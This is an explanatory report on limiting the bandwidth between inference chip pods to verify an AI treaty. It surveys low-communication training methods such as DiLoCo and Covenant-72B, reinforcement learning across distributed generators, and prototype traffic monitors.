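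Loading a model is much harder. At 125 KB/s, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load into a pod. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest periodically switching the pod to a fast connection, for example every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the weights would load in about 16 seconds.

Pods could cheat by exchanging gradients during the fast periods. If each period lasted half an hour, the pods could spend about 1 percent of their time in ordinary training, which would weaken a hundredfold slowdown. Shorter periods would help, but even a few minutes would let the pods combine what they had learned separately over two days. It might be better to speed up only incoming data, as the bureau's 2023 example would have allowed. The operator could then load a new model quickly without giving the pods a fast way to send out gradients.

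A limit on outgoing data would also protect the weights from theft. At 125 KB/s, a thief would need 75 days to copy Llama's weights out of a pod, or less if they were compressed. Other researchers have proposed limiting uploads from data centers for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart note that preventing theft and preventing training require different speed limits. A delay of 10 hours per exchange might be enough to discourage training across pods, but a thief could wait 10 hours for a complete model.

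Images and video are a more serious problem. If an image file is 500 KB, a pod of 128 H100s could send out only 15 images per minute, and a 5 Mb/s video stream would need five times the pod's limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many pods for text only and more closely supervising those that produce images or video. Another option is to set separate limits for each direction, so that users could upload pictures but receive only text. Scher and Thiergart accept that blocking image and video services might be costly, but think it could be worthwhile given the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

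The equipment would probably be cheap, since manufacturers could adapt existing technology. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to add some cost, and physical security could be expensive if the agreement requires strong protection.

### A limit that is easy to change

Because the limit is in the network equipment, governments could adjust it as training methods improve. A limit built into the chips could become outdated while the chips were still in use. If manufacturers had built the bureau's 1 GB/s into fixed sets in 2023, those chips would now have far more outside bandwidth than a low-communication training run might need. Governments could also relax the limit if large training runs became safe. Scher and Thiergart consider it convenient that a country could easily leave the agreement if it chose to.

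But the same flexibility would make the agreement easy to break. A government that decided to leave could switch every pod to its fast connection and have a working training cluster, with the chips, power and cooling already in place. Cameras would reveal the switch but could not prevent it, so they are more useful against a country that cheats secretly than against one that leaves openly. Scher and Thiergart compare this risk to the US withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which followed a change in domestic priorities. They conclude that a limit meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than network equipment.

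They also point out that permanent restrictions have the same weakness over such a long period, because a country could build its own unrestricted chips. A fixed set would still take more work to undo than a switch, since the operator would have to defeat the security of at least one device in each pod. But regulators would have to choose the pod's size and the speed of its outside links before the chips left the factory, and O'Gara and colleagues list both as open questions.

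## Training large models over slow links

Scher and Thiergart based their 1 Mb/s limit on a rough 2024 estimate of how far developers could cut the data exchanged between pods. Since then, volunteers have trained a model of 72 billion weights over the internet, and Google has trained smaller ones across distant data centers. These results make it possible to check the estimate.

### How DiLoCo works

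Most of these runs use some version of DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Instead of averaging gradients after every step, groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. One round works like this:

1. Every group starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each group i trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer, and ends with different weights, θᵢ.
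3. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved, and the k groups average these changes:

   Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

   Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k

4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average change as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights:

   v ← μv + Δ

   θ ← θ − η(μv + Δ)

The outer learning rate η sets how far the shared weights move. The running total v carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, and μ, often 0.9, sets how much. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the new shared weights would be the average of the groups' weights. Douillard and colleagues tried this rule and got worse models.

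A set of changes is as large as a set of gradients, so the saving comes entirely from exchanging them less often. The main experiment in the 2023 study used a model of 150 million weights, eight groups and 64,000 steps. At 32 bits per value, one set of changes takes up 600 MB, so each group would send:

- with ordinary training: 64,000 × 600 MB = 38.4 TB
- with DiLoCo and H = 500: 128 × 600 MB = 77 GB

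The model's perplexity was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a model trained the ordinary way with the same data and computing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Exchanging changes even less often did some harm, as perplexity was 2.9 percent higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

Adding more groups soon brought little benefit. Going from eight groups to 64 used eight times as much data and computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This matters for a treaty because an operator with small pods would need many of them for a large training run.

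### From 150 million to 72 billion weights

Jaghouar and colleagues repeated the method in 2024 with a model of 1.1 billion weights. Scher and Thiergart report that with 125 steps between exchanges, the result was slightly worse than with ordinary training, and with 500 steps it was worse still.

Later that year the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, over the internet. It used up to 14 groups of eight H100s. Each group trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. The groups then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging their changes to the weights as 8-bit numbers, so the chips were computing 82 percent of the time.

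The chips waited because DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent but not the peak. When an exchange is due, every group has to send a full set of changes at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in three ways. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanges them at different times, lets each group continue training while a fragment is in transit, and rounds the changes to 4 bits.

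In one test, researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on 25 billion tokens, using two groups of chips and 100 steps between exchanges. Ordinary training would have moved 441 TB between the groups, while the new method moved 1.10 TB and produced an equally good model. They estimated that over a 1 Gb/s link, ordinary training would take 109 hours and the new method 0.88 hours. With unlimited bandwidth, either method would take 0.67 hours.

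The groups can't wait indefinitely for a fragment, though. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test without fragments, in which a model of 1.5 billion weights continued training for five steps while the whole set of changes was in transit. Training broke down after about 900 steps.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how the drop in quality, judged by the model's prediction error (its "loss"), depends on model size and the number of groups. They tuned each method separately for models of up to 2.4 billion weights, with 30 steps between exchanges.

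| Weights | Change in loss with 2 groups | With 4 groups | With 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Larger models suffer less, but the penalty with four groups was about the same at 10 billion weights as at 2.4 billion, so it may not disappear with size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these figures that going from one group to eight does about as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as ordinary training for the same quality. By the same rule, Scher and Thiergart's 128 pods would need about 2.6 times as much. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used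 eight groups or fewer.

Google has since developed the method for much larger clusters. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each group runs at its own speed, and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as with ordinary training. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company also trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods.

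The main purpose was to cope with broken chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, an ordinary cluster did useful work only 58 percent of the time because of failures, compared with 88 percent for eight independent groups. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to improve low-communication training even when they have fast links. This weakens the argument that developers have had little incentive to find out how far they can reduce communication.

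The largest of these models is probably Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run as the largest of its kind up to March 2026. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200s could join, and up to 20 groups contributed to each round. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then exchanged their changes to the weights, which took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing about 94 percent of the time.

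The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as HellaSwag. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links, but it shows that training over the internet can produce a working model of this size. An earlier model trained this way, Nous Research's Consilience, had 40 billion weights and scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

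| Run or study | Weights in largest model | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Links between groups | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 400 million | 8 | 500 | no speed given | slightly better at 150 million |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | internet | no matched test |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 4 billion | 2 | 100 | 1–5 Gb/s, simulated | about equal |
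| Scaling study, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | simulated | 0.3% higher loss |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | 0.84 Gb/s, simulated | about equal |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | internet | no matched test |

### Making each exchange smaller

Developers can also compress the changes. Quantization uses fewer bits for each value, and sparsification sends only some of the values, usually the largest. Both discard information, but with error feedback, a group keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next exchange.

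Covenant-72B combined all three. In the method's formulas, e is the stored remainder, β = 0.95 makes old remainders fade slowly, and C stands for the compression:

sent = C(βe + Δᵢ)

new e = βe + Δᵢ − sent

The software divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest values in each block. Every value needs 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes:

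64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

At 32 bits per value, the full block would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much, which is the compression Lidin and colleagues report. Scher and Thiergart measured their hundredfold compression against 16-bit gradients, and by that measure Covenant-72B achieved 73-fold compression. Scher and Thiergart's evidence came from fine-tuning, and Covenant-72B now provides an almost equally good result from pre-training.

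Coarser rounding alone eventually raises the loss sharply. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that rounding the changes to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and to 1 bit by 83 percent. Covenant-72B could use 2 bits, probably because it sent only the largest values and corrected the errors later.

The link speeds reported for Covenant-72B are too slow for the reported exchange time. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mb/s for sending and 500 Mb/s for receiving. Compressed in this way, 72 billion weights come to about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to send at 110 Mb/s, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. Each group also had to download the changes from up to 19 others, or about 37 GB, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. Either some of the connections were faster than the stated limits, or the groups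 transferred some of the data while training.

### Splitting the model over slow links

Memory remains an obstacle even with DiLoCo and compression, because every group must hold a complete copy of the model and its training state. DiLoCo adds to this by having each group also store the last shared weights and the outer optimizer's running total. Douillard and colleagues calculate in the streaming study that this adds two-thirds to the memory needed, although most of the extra data can sit in the host computer's cheaper memory.

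Pipeline parallelism avoids the problem because each participant holds only a few layers. But participants must pass data between stages during every step instead of waiting 100 steps to exchange it. This steady traffic is the bottleneck, and DiLoCo doesn't reduce it.

This flow becomes easier to handle as models grow. If each token is represented by d values between layers, doubling d doubles the data sent but roughly quadruples the computing in each layer, so the links have about twice as long to deliver each value. Ryabinin and colleagues used this relationship in SWARM, a pipeline method for unreliable computers with slow connections. Scher and Thiergart note that SWARM trained models of 1 billion weights efficiently over links of 500 Mb/s. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a later public run, based on SWARM, with a model of 7.5 billion weights.

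Later versions compress the activations as well. The startup Pluralis Research designs its models so that the activations vary in only a small number of directions. If a token's 4,000 values can vary in only 40 directions, for example, 40 numbers are enough to describe them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes using this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. Each of the model's seven stages ran on several computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Computers holding the same layers averaged a small fraction of their weights from time to time, without stopping work.

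The run took 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, which joined and left throughout. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second and was 63 percent as efficient as an H100 cluster in one place. The finished model was almost as good as one trained centrally. Avraham and colleagues say the compression between stages was about a hundredfold.

### How far behind the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about a seventh of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and an eightieth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

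Epoch AI also found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, the two would meet after about five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen so soon because the volunteers would need far more chips. It compares them with two other networks:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.
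- The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data center capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Only the second would be large enough to match the frontier of late 2025. Runs since then don't suggest the gap is closing quickly. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, which was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth as much as either.

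However, a shortage of chips explains more of this gap than slow links do. Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to limit such runs any time soon, and concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible. A government with a large serving fleet would already have the chips it needed. For a treaty that limits the links between pods, the amount of data each pod must send therefore matters more than how quickly volunteers can catch up.

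### Testing the 13.1 MB/s estimate

Scher and Thiergart assumed that a pod of 128 H100s could help train Llama 3.1 405B at full speed while sending and receiving only 13.1 MB/s. The published methods can be applied to the same pod, which takes 6.2 seconds per step:

rate = (405 billion × bits sent per weight ÷ 8) ÷ (steps between exchanges × 6.2 seconds)

| Method | Bits sent per weight | Steps between exchanges | Rate needed for full speed | Limit for a hundredfold slowdown |
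|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16 | 1 | 131 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s |
| INTELLECT-1 | 8 | 100 | 650 MB/s | 6.5 MB/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 | 100 | 330 MB/s | 3.3 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B | 0.22 | 30 | 60 MB/s | 600 KB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart's estimate | 0.16 | 100 | 13.1 MB/s | 131 KB/s |
| Covenant-72B's compression, exchanged as rarely as in the 2023 study | 0.22 | 500 | 3.6 MB/s | 36 KB/s |

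None of the runs in the table achieved as large a reduction as Scher and Thiergart assumed. Even with Covenant-72B's settings, the pod would have to send 4.5 times as much data as they allowed for. On this evidence, a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) is strict enough, with some margin, for the methods that developers have used on large models.

But much of that margin depends on how long a step takes. Covenant-72B's groups processed 393,000 tokens per step, three times as many as Llama's pods. If the pod used batches that large, its steps would take three times as long and it would need only 20 MB/s. Developers usually avoid very large batches because the model then learns less from each token, but Charles and colleagues found that large batches hurt DiLoCo less than ordinary training.

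The last row of the table would require a stricter limit. That row combines two results that nobody has shown to work together in a large model, and the 1.1-billion-weight replication lost quality at 500 steps. But a developer could avoid a hundredfold slowdown with fewer than 500 steps between exchanges. The pod needs 85 KB/s to receive users' prompts, so a lower limit would slow the service. A limit of 85 KB/s slows training a hundredfold only if training needs at least 8.5 MB/s. With Covenant-72B's compression and Llama's ordinary batches, the requirement would fall to that level at about 210 steps between exchanges. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps in smaller models and found that larger models lost less quality from longer intervals.

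The limit can therefore be about seven times inference traffic if Covenant-72B is the best that developers can do, but only 1.5 times if Scher and Thiergart's estimate is right. Separate limits on incoming and outgoing traffic would leave more room. Answers take up only about 17 KB/s, so an outgoing limit at that level would make training at least a hundred times slower if it needed to send 1.7 MB/s or more.

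Slow incoming links would also be a problem for Covenant-72B's way of sharing changes, because each group downloads the compressed changes from all the others. With 128 pods training Llama, each would have to download about 1.4 TB per exchange, more than the uncompressed weights. A central server could average the changes first, but because the pods select different values, the average would contain changes to most of the weights and need compressing again. A rule that left incoming links fast, to make loading new models easier, would remove this obstacle.

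Pipeline training now looks more threatening than it did in 2024. In Scher and Thiergart's pipeline example, the slowdown falls to 16-fold if developers can compress activations a hundredfold, and Pluralis-8B achieved about that much compression. But the slowdown would still be about 50-fold if the model in the example had as many values per token as Llama. Pluralis-8B's participants also had links of hundreds of megabits per second, often for a single graphics card.

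Other results suggest that the limit would work. Published methods tolerate delays of five to ten steps, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that a pod could complete during one exchange at 1 Mb/s. The longest interval in the 2023 study was 2,000 steps, with a small model. Dividing a run among many pods also increases the compute needed to reach the same quality. Epoch AI's rule implies that 128 pods would need 2.6 times as much. Before counting that extra compute, 128 pods linked at 1 Mb/s would train about as fast as 1.2 pods with fast links. If the rule holds, all 128 together would make about half as much progress as a single pod training alone.

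## Reinforcement learning, where most of the computing is inference

Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training, largely to make models better at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. A limit on the links between pods slows training by slowing the exchange of gradients, but most of the chips used in reinforcement learning never exchange gradients. They run the current model to produce attempts at tasks, known as rollouts, and a smaller group of chips uses the results to update the model. A rule that allows unlimited inference may therefore allow most of the computing that reinforcement learning needs.

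### One round of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide each round into four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Hardware | What crosses the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | The model writes several attempts at each task | Inference chips | Tasks in, text out |
| Score | A program checks the answers, or another model judges them | Ordinary processors or inference chips | Text in, scores out |
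| Update | Forward and backward passes over the attempts change the weights | Training cluster | Gradients, inside the cluster |
| Send | The generators receive the new weights | Network | Weights, to every group of generators |

A common way to learn from the scores is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

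Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although they took just as long to generate.

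Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as learning from it. But generation takes more chip time than that ratio suggests, because memory speed limits decoding and developers discard many of the attempts. In a system that waits for the whole batch, a few very long attempts also keep all the other chips waiting.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the startup that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, showed in 2025 that the generators can be far from the training cluster and from each other. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model with 32 billion weights on rollouts from volunteers' machines around the world, while one trusted cluster updated the weights. The company started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and used 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming.

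In each round, the volunteers' machines produced 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in all. The cluster then updated the weights eight times, using 512 attempts each time. Because volunteers could cheat, for example by running a smaller model, trusted machines recomputed a sample of their work, typically within a minute.

Generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, or 82 percent of the total. One reason is that Jaghouar and colleagues discarded every problem on which all attempts scored the same, and kept generating until they had a full batch of useful ones.

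After each round, the cluster had to send 62 GB of new weights to every generator. Software called SHARDCAST cut the weights into pieces and distributed them through relay servers. A generator could start downloading before a relay had the whole set, and it favored the relays that had been delivering fastest. The broadcast took 14 minutes on average, which works out to about 590 Mb/s.

The generators kept working during the broadcast with the weights they had, so the cluster learned from attempts by a version of the model that was two rounds old. In an earlier test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four rounds did not hurt learning. In the run with shorter reasoning, the cluster took about 22 minutes to make its updates, and the next batch was ready about 22 minutes after each broadcast, so the training chips were rarely idle.

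The finished model scored 78.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 percent for QwQ-32B. The score rose from 66.1 to 67.8 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. The run shows that the method works with scattered generators, but not that the method can greatly improve a model.

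Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger improvement. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts and downloaded updated weights from ordinary cloud storage, with no direct connection to the training cluster. The model's score on Cursor's own programming test rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent, though some of the gain may have come from the extra training on code.

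### How much of training is generation

How much this matters for a treaty depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, and how much of that is generation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a large shift toward reinforcement learning since then. xAI said in 2025 that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to train Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Taken literally, that would mean reinforcement learning made up about half of the model's training compute, but the phrase is not a precise figure. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5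 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company put more of its effort into post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

The shift continued in 2026. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that major gains in ability were coming from more reinforcement learning, although developers were still refining pre-training. The newsletter Handy AI reported in *Model Drop* (2026) that Cursor's own post-training accounted for 85 percent of all the compute behind Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, but did not give the share used for reinforcement learning. In November, Lambert warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that the most advanced post-training was rapidly moving out of reach for groups with fewer resources, much as pre-training had by early 2023.

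The best measurements come from an openly documented model for which reinforcement learning's share was much smaller. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded the energy used to train the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. For the reasoning model with 32 billion weights, the last stages, mostly reinforcement learning, took 6 percent of the energy of the final training runs. Counting experiments and failed runs would raise that share, because they made up more than 90 percent of the chip time spent on reinforcement learning, compared with 68.5 percent for pre-training.

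*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how much of a fixed amount of compute developers should devote to reinforcement learning. The best share rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. These models are far too small to establish the best share for a leading model.

There is more agreement on how much of reinforcement learning is generation. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes its growing share to longer reasoning.

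| Study or run | What it measures | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies cited by Gholipour and colleagues | Time per round | About 70%, 85% and over 90% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, own tests | Time per round | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning |
| *SortedRL* | Computing resources, with attempts of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
| INTELLECT-2 | Arithmetic operations | 82% |
| Olmo 3, 32-billion reasoning model | Energy of the last training stages | 87% |

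Morrison and colleagues call the text generation in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning "functionally identical" to serving a model at large scale. Generation took about eight times as long as the model updates, and the training chips spent roughly 75 percent of their time waiting for it.

The shares in the table measure different things. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. Reinforcement learning therefore takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. If reinforcement learning made up half of a model's training, and generation made up 80 percent of reinforcement learning, inference would make up 40 percent of all training. In Olmo 3's final runs, inference used only about 5 percent of the energy.

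### Sending weights through a 1 Mb/s link

The 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart propose for each pod would hardly affect the text that generators send back. If each of INTELLECT-2's 4,096 attempts were 10,000 tokens long, a full batch would be about 87 MB at 17 bits per token. A single pod could send it in 12 minutes. But the new weights are about 700 times as large, and would take much longer to arrive:

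62 GB ÷ 125 KB/s = 496,000 seconds, or 5.7 days

The same transfer took 14 minutes over the internet. In 5.7 days, INTELLECT-2's cluster could have completed about 375 rounds of updates, so it would have been learning from attempts by a version of the model hundreds of rounds old. Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of no more than four rounds. If the cluster waited for each transfer instead, 200 rounds would take more than three years.

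The limit would delay smaller transfers less. Cursor sends only the changes since the previous version, which compress to a few gigabytes even for a model with a trillion weights. At 1 Mb/s, sending 5 GB would take 11 hours. *SortedRL* reports that generating a batch with a reasoning model of 32 billion weights usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, so sending each update would still take more than 30 times as long as generating a batch.

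Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast connection every 48 hours for loading models, which would also let in a complete set of new weights each time. At INTELLECT-2's pace, that is about once every 130 rounds, far less often than any of these runs updated its generators.

### Whether serving capacity is training capacity

Opponents of selling H20 chips to China argued that chips for serving models also help to improve them. The same objection applies to a treaty that leaves inference unlimited, because a large serving fleet could do most of the computing for reinforcement learning without fast links between its pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that link limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning, and leave open whether it could produce large gains in ability under such limits. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, concludes that link limits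 alone might hardly slow this kind of training, but adds in a later note that it looks feasible to develop further checks at short notice.

One reply is that the weight updates still need a training cluster. If slow links confine that cluster to one pod, they also limit how much the rest of the fleet can contribute. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, one pod doing updates would need four or five pods doing generation, so a fleet of 128 pods would train only about five and a half times as fast as one pod working alone. But Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of the computing to grow, because on harder tasks fewer attempts will be useful for learning. A single training pod could then use more of the fleet.

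Inspectors could also control which weights enter the pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading each model onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is permitted before passing it on. Ordinary serving needs new weights far less often than reinforcement learning does. If the rule allowed one new model a month, users would lose little, but a developer could update the generators only 12 times a year. The operator would need an exception to fix a dangerous fault quickly. The check would also reduce the secrecy that makes link limits attractive, since the verifier would need some way to recognize the weights.

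The strongest argument for the limit is that it still obstructs pre-training, which reinforcement learning doesn't replace. INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 both started from models that other developers had trained. Under a treaty, operators could keep improving the models they had, but would struggle to pre-train much larger ones. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover post-training or inference. Composer 2 suggests why, since Cursor made an existing model much better at programming without pre-training a new one. A treaty meant to stop models from becoming more capable, and not just larger, would therefore need to control transfers of weights as well as gradients.

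## Checking that a cluster stays inference-only

A treaty that relies on limiting the links between chips needs a way to check that the limits stay in place. In 2026 researchers began testing equipment for this. Measuring the traffic on a link proved fairly easy. It is harder to be sure that the measurements haven't been falsified and that they cover every link.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype under the supervision of Aaron Scher, one of the two people behind the 1 Mb/s proposal. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s. The Ethernet link between the servers could carry 100 Gb/s, or 12.5 GB/s, in each direction. A program on each server counted the bytes and packets passing through the network card and reported the totals every 15 seconds. Another program raised an alarm if the traffic exceeded a threshold. Neither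 program inspected the content of the traffic.

For the training tests, Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned existing language models on web text. For the serving tests, they had models produce text, images and short videos.

| Work | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B; Mixtral 3.7B (mixture of experts) | 2–3 GB/s, steady |
| DiLoCo training | Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
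| Text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Five-second videos | Wan 2.2 | Under 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Ordinary training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as generating text. Part of this gap comes from the training method, which split the weights across both servers, so they had to exchange weights as well as gradients in every step. The text model fit on one server. An operator with slow links would choose a training method that sends less data.

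Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s, based mainly on comparing graphs of the different workloads. Image requests came closest to the limit. The servers received one every two seconds, and that rate could have risen by less than 50 percent before traffic reached the limit. Loading a model exceeded it.

The DiLoCo test was meant to imitate an operator trying to hide a training run. Each server trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging its changes to the weights. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still flagged the run because traffic spiked during each exchange.

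However, detecting a run is different from slowing it down. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep a forbidden run from finishing in a reasonable time, but the training traffic they report was far faster. At 1 MB/s, the 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours to send, while the ordinary run needed about an hour and a half to send 10 TB at 2 GB/s. If both runs did the same amount of training, the limit would have made training roughly 20 times slower, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

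Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many weaknesses in their test. It used small models and four A100s without NVLink, which are a poor substitute for a real serving cluster. They tried only a basic version of DiLoCo and did not test reinforcement learning. The monitor covered the main network card and the connections inside each server, but not the separate networks that data centers use for management. Most importantly, the operator ran all the monitoring software on its own machines and could have falsified the reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and consider it useful only for building confidence within one country. They estimate that engineers could install something similar in a few person-weeks.

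### Moving the limiter out of the operator's software

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering company, built a limiter at about the same time. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it restricts each tray, one of the computers that slide into a rack, using a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processors, so it can enforce a limit separately from the computer it serves. The limiter would not slow NVLink connections between trays, which bypass the card, so it would suit a pod that fills a whole rack. But the verifier would still have to know what software the card was running and that the tray had no other connection out of the pod.

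Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that puts the limiter outside the servers, where each pod connects to the rest of the data center. The limiter could be ordinary network equipment because it only has to measure and slow traffic. Two rival governments could each supply one and install them in series, so neither would have to trust the other's device. Lucid Computing, a startup, had not yet built the system when it published the design.

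The company proposes a much looser limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute, for a pod of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. It estimates that text prompts would need at most 5 or 6 MB/s, including the overhead of ordinary web traffic, but that prompts with many images could need 30 to 60 MB/s.

| Proposal | Pod | Limit per pod | Limit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
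| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 MB/s | 1,700 KB/s |

These limits are hard to compare because the amount of data a pod must send to exchange gradients depends on the model, not on its number of chips. A per-chip limit that is strict for a pod of two can therefore be loose for a large pod. For example, 500 KB/s per chip would give a 128-chip pod a total of 64 MB/s. That is slightly more than the pod would need to train Llama 3.1 405B at full speed with the methods used for Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet.

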